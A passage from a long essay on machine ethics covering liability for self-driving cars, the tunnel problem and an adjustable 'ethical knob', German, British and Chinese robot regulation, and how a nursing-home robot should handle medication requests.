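In every row, slowing down would prevent $1,000 of harm for $600, but the company does it only in the first. Casey acknowledges that firms have a reason to minimise only "justiciable" harm, the kind that courts will make them pay for. He also lists complications such as insurance, legal uncertainty and bad publicity, but quotes another scholar's view that these matter only "at the edges". The last row suggests that such effects can still change a company's decision, because three fairly small shortfalls are enough to reverse it.

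Minor harms almost entirely escape liability. If a robot makes 2,000 people a year step aside, and each loses fifty cents' worth of time and patience, it also does $1,000 of harm, but nobody sues over fifty cents. Most of the burdens that Cheon and Shin saw in Seoul were of this kind. Liability can also fail to deter serious harms, because a small company may not have enough money to pay a huge award for a death. California partly addresses this by requiring companies that test self-driving cars to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds.

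Casey's example shows how a self-driving car's behaviour can depend on the details of liability law. Five teenagers chase a ball into the road, and the car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, seriously injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for injuries whoever was at fault, so the car swerves because that means one payout rather than five. Where the law recognises contributory negligence, the car hits the teenagers, because their own carelessness bars their claims and the company owes them nothing.

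The two situations are morally the same, and Casey concludes that citizens must improve the law. That conclusion fits poorly with the view that the public should leave the matter to companies. His best real example also supports a public role. He observes that Tesla's Autopilot kept close to the posted speed limit, and that nobody expected Tesla to write a treatise on the morally correct speed. Unlike an award of damages, a speed limit is fixed in advance by a public body, as a minimum standard for robots would be.

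One advantage of lawsuits over a collective standard is that a court can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a danger that nobody imagined when the standard was written. A manufacturer that expects this has a reason to search for dangers that the rules don't mention.

### Whose life is it?

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, thought neither companies nor legislators should make some of these decisions. In his "tunnel problem" (Robohub, *An ethical dilemma*, 2014), you are in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you.

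Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no obviously correct answer, and that for the passenger it is an end-of-life decision. Doctors leave such decisions to their patients, who choose whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated. Imposing treatment without consent is paternalism, and Millar thinks an engineer who settles the problem in advance risks "paternalism by design". A very old passenger might always want to save the child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to save a deer. Millar doesn't expect passengers to decide everything, since medicine too requires explicit consent only for serious decisions.

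The comparison with medicine fails because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks their own life, while a passenger who tells the car to drive on sacrifices the child's. The philosopher Roger Crisp discussed Millar's idea in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, and a reader there suggested a better comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

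Consent does cover the choice to take on more danger. An old woman travelling alone who wants her car to hit the wall is giving up only her own life, and no pedestrian could reasonably complain. If she has a friend in the back seat, she needs the friend's consent too. A robotaxi's owner is a company that isn't in the car, so it can't claim a patient's right to decide. Millar's argument defends passengers who choose to take on more danger fairly well, but it doesn't defend owners who want to shift danger onto other people.

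Crisp offers a different reason to let people choose. The tunnel problem may have a right answer that we know only roughly, in which case individuals should choose for themselves within the plausible range. But he also argues that passengers who want to avoid doing wrong have a reason to swerve into the wall, because some people think it is wrong to run over the child, while hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to die saving one. Another reader replied that people admire this sacrifice because it is voluntary, and few would approve of forcing it on anyone. The reply seems right, so a law requiring such sacrifices would need a stronger justification than that heroism is permissible.

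### How would an ethical knob work?

Owners could make these choices with a dial. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine one that runs from altruist, which puts other people first, through impartial to egoist, which puts the passengers first. The dial's position, *x*, is the weight the car gives to a passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight it gives to another person's. At 0.6, a passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as another person's.

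The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the action with the lower result. In one of the paper's examples, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 90% chance of killing someone else. At a setting of 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk were 70% instead, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

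This looks like mild favouritism, but the effect grows quickly as the owner turns the dial. Suppose driving on is certain to kill a pedestrian. The car will then do so whenever the passenger's risk from swerving is greater than (1 − *x*)/*x*:

| Weight on the passenger's life | The car kills the pedestrian if swerving is more dangerous to the passenger than |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (impartial) | 100%, so never |
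| 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues are uneasy about the bottom of this range. At 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian rather than swerve, which would carry a 2% risk of killing its passenger and otherwise harm nobody.

Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for letting the passenger choose. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else when there is no other way to escape serious danger. A programmer at a desk is in no danger, so the manufacturer may not be able to use this defence of necessity. A passenger who set the dial might be able to use it against a criminal charge, but could still owe compensation. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the defence would cover a 2% risk.

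They also expect insurers to charge egoists more. In the example of Ana and Ben, a self-protective setting lowered its owner's risk by 2 deaths per million owners a year and raised the risk to others by 4. If the insurer had to pay $5.8 million for each death, the value the US government once put on a life, the setting would add $23.20 to the owner's annual premium. An owner who valued their own life at the same figure would gain only $11.60 worth of safety, so they would choose the harm-minimising setting. But if the policy paid only $25,000 for each victim, the self-protective setting would add just ten cents to the premium, less than the added safety was worth to that owner.

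Insurance can therefore restrain selfish owners, but only where victims receive close to full compensation and insurers can see which setting the owner has chosen. Owners rich enough not to mind the premium could still choose strong self-protection. Pedestrians would then face the same danger as they would without insurance, though their claims for any injuries would be better funded.

### Different values, different cars

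People disagree about these cases even after thinking about them. When Robohub put the tunnel problem to its readers, 64% of about 110 respondents said the car should drive on and 36% said it should swerve. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that about half of each group found the question easy. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Casey cites, 68% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, 8% wouldn't, and the rest were undecided.

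A single legal answer would put many people in cars that act against their convictions, while manufacturers could sell them different cars. The poll gives this idea some support, since 44% wanted the passenger to decide, 33% lawmakers and only 12% manufacturers or designers. Robohub found that 63% of those who chose manufacturers or designers did so because of their technical expertise. The poll's respondents were readers of a robotics website, and more than four in five were men, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

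But a market responds only to the values of people who buy. A pedestrian who thinks cars should protect people on foot can't choose the setting of the car coming towards her. Manufacturers would still have to decide how the car should treat her, and they would have more reason to consult their customers than to consult her.

A minimum standard also doesn't have to settle the tunnel problem. It could forbid a car to kill a pedestrian to avoid a 5% chance of injuring someone inside, and leave the tunnel to individual conscience. Millar himself doesn't think that anything goes: according to Crisp, he says it would be absurd to let an owner choose a car that swerves only to avoid men. (One of Crisp's readers doubted that there was a consensus even on this, so legislators shouldn't expect everyone to accept whatever limits they choose.)

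Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology, already combines fixed rules with different driving styles. According to WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), its software follows rules such as not cutting in recklessly, taking care where visibility is poor, and avoiding a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another. Carmakers can then adjust the software so that a sports car drives more aggressively than a minivan. The company chose these rules itself, so they aren't a collective standard, but they show that engineers can build in minimum rules and still leave customers a choice.

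### Choice within limits

Schwitzgebel has different worries from Contissa and colleagues but proposes nearly the same arrangement, in which owners choose within limits the public sets. Schwitzgebel would let parents give priority to a child in the back seat, and let other people pick a car more self-sacrificing than a government could fairly require. Contissa and colleagues want each legal system to fix a "threshold for acceptable selfishness". A manufacturer whose cars allowed more selfish settings would be liable along with the passenger.

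For example, a law could cap the weight on a passenger's life at 0.75. An owner could choose any setting from altruist to moderately egoist, but every car would swerve to avoid certainly killing a pedestrian unless swerving had more than a one-in-three chance of killing the passenger. The law could also set a minimum weight for passengers who haven't agreed to a generous setting, such as children or people in a taxi.

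Manufacturers could still decide how their cars meet the limits, and improve those cars without asking permission. Owners could act on their own values as long as they didn't push too much danger onto others. The cap would also limit the prisoner's dilemma without ending it, because manufacturers could still compete for nervous buyers by moving towards 0.75. Most cars might end up there, so legislators should choose a cap they would accept in every car on the road, instead of a loose one they expect few people to use.

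This cap would probably not satisfy Bracanović, who objects to the state deciding who should be sacrificed. If driving on would certainly kill a pedestrian and swerving had a 20% chance of killing the passenger, the car would have to swerve whatever the passenger wanted. A defender of the cap can answer that the passenger chose to travel in a heavy machine that endangers others, while the pedestrian was only walking. Winfield's worry about adjustable settings also remains, since the cap protects nobody if an owner or an intruder can remove it.

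The limits would matter more for ordinary driving than for tunnels. One of Crisp's readers imagined manufacturers finding that their cars would hit almost no pedestrians or cyclists at 80% of the speed limit, though journeys would take 25% longer. The reader expected most owners to override the slower speed if they could. A legislature could make the slower speed compulsory on streets where people walk and cycle and optional on motorways, where an owner in a hurry endangers far fewer of them.

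## What have governments and standards bodies already fixed?

Contissa and colleagues want each legal system to decide how far a self-driving car may favor its passengers over other people. Germany has already done roughly that by barring cars from putting their passengers' safety above that of people outside. Britain has chosen a benchmark for how safely self-driving cars must drive overall, and China is planning a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots.

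### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on self-driving cars in 2016. It first met on 30 September, a week before the Mercedes interview appeared. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, the head of Germany's consumer federation, and executives from Volkswagen and Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes.

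The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Most concern ordinary safety. Public authorities should license self-driving cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and the cars should drive defensively enough that dilemmas rarely arise. Cars should almost never hand control to a person abruptly, and they should record whether the person or the car was in control. Together, these two rules would make it much harder for a manufacturer to escape blame by having the car hand control to a human a second before a crash.

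Three rules deal with accidents that a car can't avoid:

- Rule 7 puts human life above property and animals. A car must accept damage to these if it can prevent injury to a person.
- Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. These depend on the situation, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and forbids programmers to offset victims against one another. But it adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who don't.

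Rule 9 is hard to apply because its parts conflict. A car that steers away from three people and hits one reduces the number of injuries, but it does so by offsetting one victim against three.

The commission's members couldn't agree on how to justify the rule, and their report draws on two arguments that support different conclusions. The first comes from a Federal Constitutional Court judgment that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. The second is that when an engineer programs a car, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everybody's risk equally was in the interest even of the person it later kills.

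Equal reduction is a hard condition to meet. Suppose cars always spare the larger group, and this cuts the risk for people who travel as families from 10 deaths per million to 7 (these figures are invented). A cyclist usually rides alone and so is usually in the smaller group, and her risk might rise from 10 to 11. The average risk still falls, but she has no selfish reason to accept the program, so the argument doesn't justify it to her.

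The commission refused in principle to offset lives against one another. Though it admitted that its experts disagreed, it still found that a car might be allowed to minimise harm when several people are already in danger. The German jurist Josef Kohler had described such a case in 1915, in which a driver can't stop and will kill somebody whether he goes straight ahead, left or right. Kohler thought a court certainly shouldn't punish the driver for steering.

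Kohler's answer doesn't settle what an engineer should program. A court judging one driver afterwards can excuse him because he had a fraction of a second to react, without recommending what he did, but an engineer decides calmly and in advance for every car of a model. The commission gives much the same warning in Rule 8 and asks for an independent public agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

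### From recommendations to law

Germany's parliament turned part of this into law with the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021. A government decree of June 2022 added what German lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its passengers' lives only by endangering other people, the rule forbids the car to treat those people's protection as less important than its passengers'.

| Choice | Ethics commission, 2017 | Act and decree, 2021–22 |
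|---|---|---|
| People or property | Accept damage to property and animals to prevent injury | Human life has the highest priority |
| One kind of person or another | No distinction by age, gender or condition | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Fewer people or more | No offsetting, though reducing injuries generally may be justifiable | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| Passengers or people outside | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | People outside must not rank below passengers |

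The Federal Motor Transport Authority has to approve a car model before anyone may use it on public roads. To get approval, the maker has to show that the car's accident-avoidance system complies with these rules.

The rules take several choices away from owners. A maker could perhaps sell the ethical knob in Germany, but the dial would have to stop at 0.5, the impartial position. Parents couldn't set the car to prioritize their own child in the back seat over a child on a bicycle. Millar's animal lover couldn't have her car hit a wall to save a deer, at least if the crash might kill her.

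The European Union adopted similar rules in August 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation forbids manufacturers to weigh people by personal characteristics or to put life inside the vehicle above life outside it. A car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable other road users are, which on paper somewhat favours cyclists and pedestrians.

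### What German law leaves open

Neither the Act nor the decree settles whether a car should steer towards one person to avoid three. The legislature left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but didn't require offsetting either. Since every car will do something in such a case, the decision falls to its manufacturer. One manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce harm means hitting the smaller group, while another could keep its cars going straight.

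The law also leaves unclear how much risk passengers may have to bear for other people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a self-driving minibus is carrying four passengers when a rock falls into its lane. If the minibus brakes and stays in the lane, each passenger has a 5% chance of dying. If it swerves, the passengers are safe but a cyclist has a 15% chance of dying. Staying in the lane means 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 expected deaths, and swerving means 0.15.

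The duty to reduce harm favours swerving. The Mercedes rule forbids the maker to rank the cyclist below the passengers, but the rule can plausibly be read in two ways. If it means only that each life counts equally, the minibus may swerve because 0.15 is less than 0.20. If it means that passengers can't escape danger by moving it onto someone who was safe, the minibus must stay where it is. The commission's rule against sacrificing the uninvolved supports the second reading if a cyclist counts as uninvolved, but the decree doesn't contain that rule.

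The commission held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, but the legislature didn't write this into the Act, so passengers have no clear guarantee against being sacrificed. A car that accepted a 90% risk to its one passenger to spare a pedestrian a 10% risk would not break the Mercedes rule. Its choice would be hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce harm, but the passenger is protected only as far as that general wording applies.

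Ordinary driving is regulated even less. The German legislature has set the general direction of the rule but none of the numbers. A company could probably cut the Munich planner's equality weight to a tenth, so that its cars passed cyclists closely, and still claim to obey the law, because the cars would count each person's risk equally in the average and ignore age and gender.

There was a reasonable argument for not fixing them. The commission acknowledged that no car could yet reliably assess how an accident would affect each person involved, so a law demanding precise comparisons of deaths might have required something engineers couldn't build. But a legislature could fix simpler quantities, such as a minimum passing distance, which requires no prediction of injuries and can be measured by an inspector.

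### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Great Britain's roads safer than they would be without such cars. The Act has no rule about whom a car should save.

A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 5 people per billion miles on average and careful, competent ones kill 3. Self-driving cars that killed 4 would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they wouldn't meet the stricter benchmark.

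The benchmark could still let a maker favour its customers. Suppose the 3 people killed by careful drivers are 2 vehicle occupants and 1 pedestrian. A self-driving car that kills 0.5 occupants and 2 pedestrians over the same distance kills fewer people in total (2.5) but twice as many pedestrians. It passes if the regulator compares total deaths, but fails if the regulator compares each group separately. Parliament's wording doesn't make clear which comparison to use, so much of the standard's moral content will depend on the Statement.

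The transport secretary must consult organisations representing industry and road users, and lay the Statement before Parliament. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. It planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Companies therefore knew the benchmark well before they knew how officials would apply it.

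To enforce the benchmark, the government will authorise vehicles that can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. Each authorised vehicle will have one company answerable for how it drives. Officials can demand information from that company, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from officials or to give them safety information that is false or misleading. This partly answers Calo's complaint about self-certification, because although the company still supplies most of the evidence, its managers risk more by distorting it.

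Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a car meets the benchmark. At 3 deaths per billion miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles would cause 0.3 deaths on average. A fleet twice as dangerous would cause 0.6, and the chance that it kills nobody is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. A record of no deaths over 100 million miles is therefore weak evidence that a fleet meets the benchmark. Regulators will have to rely on simulations, near misses and minor collisions, and decide how these relate to deaths.

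Under the British approach, makers can choose their own sensors, driving style and planning software as long as the result is safe enough, and ministers can raise the standard as cars improve without asking Parliament to rewrite the Act. German law is easier to check on the few points it covers, because an inspector can look for a forbidden weighting in the software. The British benchmark covers every mile a car drives, but it is based on an average, so it doesn't yet protect any particular person from a higher-than-average risk.

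### China's guidelines for developers

China published two documents on robot ethics within three days in late 2026, but only one is meant to lead to binding product requirements. On 30 November, the science ministry issued guidelines for people who research and develop intelligent robots. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote the guidelines. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists their principles, such as putting people first, keeping robots under human oversight, and protecting privacy.

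China's guidelines cover robots that perceive, decide and act on their own in changing surroundings. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* explains that developers should use a robot's degree of autonomy to judge how risky it is and how closely people need to supervise it. Robots must carry an obvious sign that they are robots, and people must be able to pause, adjust or stop them.

Stricter requirements apply to robots that keep learning. Developers have to specify what the robot may decide alone, what a person must supervise, and at which points the robot needs a person's confirmation. They have to assess the risks again after a major update, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting, because a robot that passed its first review may later learn to behave differently.

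*释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) quotes Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, who says robots need more caution than software because a programmer can sometimes undo a mistake on a screen, but a robot's mistake may be an irreversible physical action. Li Tao of Nankai University, also quoted in the article, interprets "putting people first" to mean that human safety takes priority when it conflicts with technical efficiency. This ranks the two values but doesn't address the harder cases in which one person's safety conflicts with another's.

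The most specific rule concerns companion robots. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, developers must not optimise the robots for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. They must also assess whether users will find it hard to leave, and must give users a way to end the relationship.

This rule is aimed at robots that favour their makers. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to make a robot that its owner is reluctant to switch off. For example, one version of a robot might say goodnight at ten o'clock, while another says it will be lonely. If more customers with the second version renew, the company may adopt it everywhere, even if no engineer made attachment the goal. A ban on certain goals would miss this, so the duty to assess what happens to users is probably the more useful half of the rule.

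Enforcement is the weak point. Liu's article describes a system in which developers bear the main responsibility and ethics committees review their work. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* points out that the guidelines aren't a mandatory product standard. A company could therefore ignore them and still meet every compulsory requirement for selling its robot.

### China's plan for a mandatory standard

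The industry ministry's proposal of 2 December would change that for humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026) write in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the proposal aims to set a unified "bottom line" for ethical design, backed by technical controls, in a field that has had no mandatory ethics rules. This is almost exactly a minimum standard, and it may become the most direct attempt by a large country to write one for robots other than cars.

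The ministry is concerned with robots that work close to people in homes, elderly care, childcare and public services. Its main requirements for how these robots treat people are brief, and the drafters still have to define something in each.

| Planned requirement | Questions for the drafters |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot while it is on | What signal would a blind person, or a person with dementia, notice and understand? |
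| The user actively confirms before intimate physical contact | Does washing a patient count, and who confirms for someone who can't? |
| The user can switch off emotional mode with one touch | Which behaviours belong to that mode? |
| The maker limits excessive emotional companionship | How much is excessive for a person who lives alone? |
| The robot doesn't induce emotional dependence | How does an inspector tell dependence from affection? |

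An inspector could test the off switch in a minute, but dependence is much harder to test because it develops over months and differs between people. The drafters could make it testable by banning particular behaviours, such as pleading with an owner not to leave. But makers would also learn from such a list which forms of persuasion remained legal.

Other planned rules would require a robot to get informed consent before collecting data, protect users automatically in private situations, and encrypt biometric records such as face scans. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) reports that stored data would have a deadline for deletion, and that whoever scraps a robot would have to destroy its data irreversibly. Each robot would also carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, says this is meant to let investigators trace an ethical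 incident to whoever is responsible. Developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers would all have duties, so the standard would cover a robot's whole life.

Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* adds that the ministry doesn't want companies to put basic companionship functions behind a paywall. If the final standard includes this, it would protect poorer users from having to pay for those functions. It would also conflict slightly with the wish to limit companionship, since a lonely person could get more of it for free.

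None of this is law yet. According to N1, the ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on whether to start the project, with 18 months allowed for drafting. If the ministry approves it soon afterwards, the drafters would have until about mid-2028. Eastern Eye calls the proposals draft standards, which overstates their progress. The requirements could change considerably before any robot has to meet them.

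N1 lists its main drafters as the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Peking University, and three robot makers, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows people from Unitree and AgiBot among the deputy chairmen of the ministry's own committee, which gives those two makers further influence over the process. UBTECH has a direct interest in the companionship rules because in June 2026 it presented humanoid companions with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions and states, with the premium versions priced at around $137,000.

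A company can have an honest reason to help write such rules. If it limits how attached customers become to its products, it could lose them to a rival with more flattering ones, and a mandatory standard would prevent that. China's Standardization Law bans making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory national standard, so rivals couldn't gain an advantage within the country by ignoring the limits.

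Some recent evidence suggests that binding Chinese rules change what companies sell. In July 2026, China banned virtual romantic relationships between minors and AI companion apps. Eastern Eye reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. But removing a function from an app is easier than redesigning a machine, and the Eastern Eye article doesn't show whether smaller companies complied.

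The ethics standard is one of nine that the ministry proposed together. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) mentions others on electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, recording systems and the management of the machines. Unlike German law, which protects a cyclist from somebody else's car, the Chinese ethics requirements mostly protect the robot's user, such as an elderly person, from the company that sold it. A visitor knocked over by a humanoid would probably have to rely on the mechanical safety standard instead.

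The ethics standard would therefore do little about the prisoner's dilemma between owners. It addresses a different conflict, in which the maker benefits from something that harms the owner. Competition may not help the owner much, because a robot that encourages dependence can be pleasant to use and buyers can't easily see its effects in a shop.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry's draft guideline from August proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on ethics and on assessing social effects. Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July. Global Times reports that they produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and officials expected over 100,000 for the full year. Even if output only stays at that rate, factories will make another 150,000 robots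 during the 18 months of drafting. Makers could perhaps add an identity signal to those robots through a software update, but tamper-proof identifiers might need new hardware.

### The same hazards in a voluntary guide

Many of these concerns appeared ten years earlier in BS 8611, the British Standards Institution guide that Winfield hoped would help honest manufacturers. The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) reports that the guide listed robot deception, robot addiction, over-dependence and self-learning systems that exceed their remit. It also covered whether an emotional bond with a robot was desirable, especially for children and old people. One of its principles was that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, which is also the purpose of China's planned identifiers.

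BS 8611 and the Chinese proposal differ greatly in what a maker has to do about a hazard. Winfield describes BS 8611 as a method for assessing a robot's ethical risks. A designer works through the possible harms and considers how to reduce them, but the guide gives no definitive answer on problems such as over-dependence. A company may conclude that its companion robot is acceptable without an off switch for emotions, or it may not consult the guide at all. The Chinese proposal would require the switch whatever the company concluded.

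The voluntary approach has an advantage where nobody knows the right answer. A designer who follows BS 8611 carefully may notice a danger specific to one robot, such as patients badly missing a therapy robot when treatment ends. A maker that is only required to install a switch might stop there. The two approaches can work together, with a few binding requirements and a voluntary guide to the risks they don't cover.

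The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, will place binding physical safety duties on robot makers that sell in Europe. It covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Its safety requirements deal mainly with injury, so most questions about emotional attachment and deception fall outside it.

Even a mandatory identity signal may not prevent deception. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the Guardian about a study in which small robots joined a nursery school. The children loved the robots and, when researchers asked, made clear that they thought the robots had more of a mind than their family pets. The children presumably knew that these were robots, so they would have learned nothing new from a constant identity signal and could still have believed that the robots understood them.

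## What should the minimum contain?

Germany, Britain and China have each fixed some rules for robots, but not the same ones. A legislature that started afresh would have to choose among many more candidates, from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws to a plain off-switch. The reasons for having a minimum at all suggest three tests:

- **An outsider can check it.** An inspector must be able to tell whether a robot complies without relying on the maker's word. Otherwise a company that cheats will gain on one that doesn't.
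- **People with different moral views can accept it.** They needn't agree on the reasons for it or think it goes far enough, but the rule will bind people who would never have bought a robot.
- **It blocks the selfish move that competition rewards.** A law that every delivery robot must carry a bell would be easy to check and would offend nobody, but the robot could still ring the bell and drive on.

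### A headache and no doctor

Pereira describes a nursing-home robot that may hand out pills only with a doctor's approval. A resident with a terrible headache asks it for painkillers when no doctor is available. In a harsher version, from Malle's 2015 article for Robohub, a cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine. That request is much riskier to grant, because too much morphine can stop a person breathing, while shops sell ordinary headache tablets to anyone.

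The robot may also lack important facts. The resident may have taken medication from his own drawer an hour ago, or his headache may be the start of a stroke. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* points out that a machine can dispense the right drug at the right dose and still be unable to judge the patient's condition.

Competition can affect the answer even when no rival robot is in the room. A care home that replaces its night nurse with a robot saves wages, and may prefer a robot that keeps residents quiet. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits may prefer one that never hands anything out.

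### Laws, sums and "do no harm"

The first of Asimov's Three Laws, from a 1942 short story, forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Obedience comes second and self-preservation third.

In the nursing home, the First Law seems to forbid both giving the resident the tablet, which might injure him, and withholding it, which leaves him in pain. The Second Law doesn't settle the choice, because the doctor's standing instruction and the resident's request are both human orders. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, writes in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016) that Asimov's stories are full of such failures. In "Liar!", a telepathic robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them, but the lies hurt them more when the truth comes out. A nursing-home robot with the same laws might similarly deceive the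 resident by giving him a sugar pill.

An inspector would also struggle to check compliance with the First Law. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics*, which a group of experts wrote for a British research council, asks how a robot could know all the ways a human might come to harm. In practice the maker would decide what the software counted as harm, and so what the law meant. The ranking of people's safety above the robot's own is more useful, because an inspector can test whether a robot will swerve into a wall and damage itself to avoid a person.

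A rule to minimise deaths is more exact, but it is of little help to a robot deciding whether to give someone a painkiller for a headache. Pereira's version applies only when deaths are unavoidable, which isn't the case here. A robot that minimised expected deaths in every situation would probably never hand out a painkiller, because painkillers are occasionally fatal, unlike ordinary headaches.

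A rule to minimise total harm at least takes the pain into account. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tablet would spare the resident three hours of headache but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stomach bleed. If the programmer treats a bleed as being as bad as 2,000 hours of headache, the tablet's expected harm is two hours, less than the three it spares, so the robot hands it over. If the programmer chooses 4,000 hours, the expected harm is four hours and the robot refuses. An inspector can't measure how many hours of headache are as bad as a bleed, and a cautious maker will choose a different number from a maker whose customers want quiet nights.

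The sum also leaves out whose tablet it is. If the robot is carrying a tablet that a doctor prescribed for another resident's sore knee, and the headache is worse, the rule would have the robot give it to the resident with the headache. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson object more generally that moral arithmetic has difficulty with justice and can allow one person to be sacrificed for the majority.

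Medical ethics has a narrower principle called nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". It forbids directly harming one person, even to benefit others, and treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. A robot that followed it would not touch the dose meant for the resident with the sore knee. It would also refuse to hand out an unapproved drug that might injure somebody, so the resident with the headache would remain in pain. Whether the robot must look for help depends on its job. If the home has put it in charge of residents' medicines, doing nothing looks much more like causing harm.

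The principle also needs a threshold, since every injection hurts and every passing car puts a cyclist at some risk. It is meant to rule out selfish actions. A robot that shoves a pedestrian aside to save its owner a minute directly harms one person for another's benefit. People who would count lives and people who refuse to count them can agree that this is wrong. They disagree about cases where a car could hit one person to avoid hitting three, as the members of Germany's ethics commission did.

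A legislature could therefore turn the uncontroversial part of nonmaleficence into a list of forbidden acts, such as pushing people out of the way or giving one patient's medicine to another, and leave out the tragic choices. The ban on pushing should cover force that serves the robot's errand but exempt force that protects the person it touches. The Andersons give the example of a robot that pushes a child over to stop him running in front of a car, which is plainly right.

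### Can a robot learn the answer?

The Andersons first wrote a program based on utilitarian calculations. According to the Great Bend Tribune, they then turned to the Scottish philosopher David Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which can outweigh another. Ross gave no fixed ranking of these duties, so the Andersons had software learn one from cases in which ethicists agree on the right decision.

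In their test case, which is almost the reverse of the painkiller case, a patient refuses a pill that a doctor has approved. The robot weighs its duties to prevent harm, to do the patient good, and to respect her autonomy. The software learned from the agreed cases that a robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect her welfare.

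The Andersons put this principle into a Nao robot. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the pill is due, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much good the pill should do and when that benefit would be lost. For example, if missing a ten o'clock pill did no harm until the evening, the robot could accept a refusal at ten, remind the patient in the afternoon, and email the overseer only once harm was close.

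Under the same principle, the robot would probably hand over an ordinary tablet for the headache, since refusing would override the resident's choice when no serious harm is likely. It would probably withhold the morphine. But the Andersons also hold that a machine shouldn't decide alone where ethicists disagree. So someone would have to find out in advance whether ethicists agree about unapproved painkillers. If they don't, the robot should call a person.

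An inspector can read a principle of this kind, which is an advantage over a network of numbers. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply by eight researchers to critics of their field, the Andersons add that people can also examine the agreed cases behind the principle.

Public acceptance is harder to get. Susan Anderson wants robots to learn from ethicists because she thinks ordinary people have "a pretty bad record". But ordinary people will have to live with the robots, and their judgments about medicine are mixed. Participants in *Ethics 4.0* rated a nurse or robot that respected a patient's refusal as warmer and more morally acceptable, but one that overrode it as more competent and trustworthy. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, 16 participants (19%) raised concerns about morality.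 One observed that a robot's morals depend on its programmer's, and asked who says the programmer is right.

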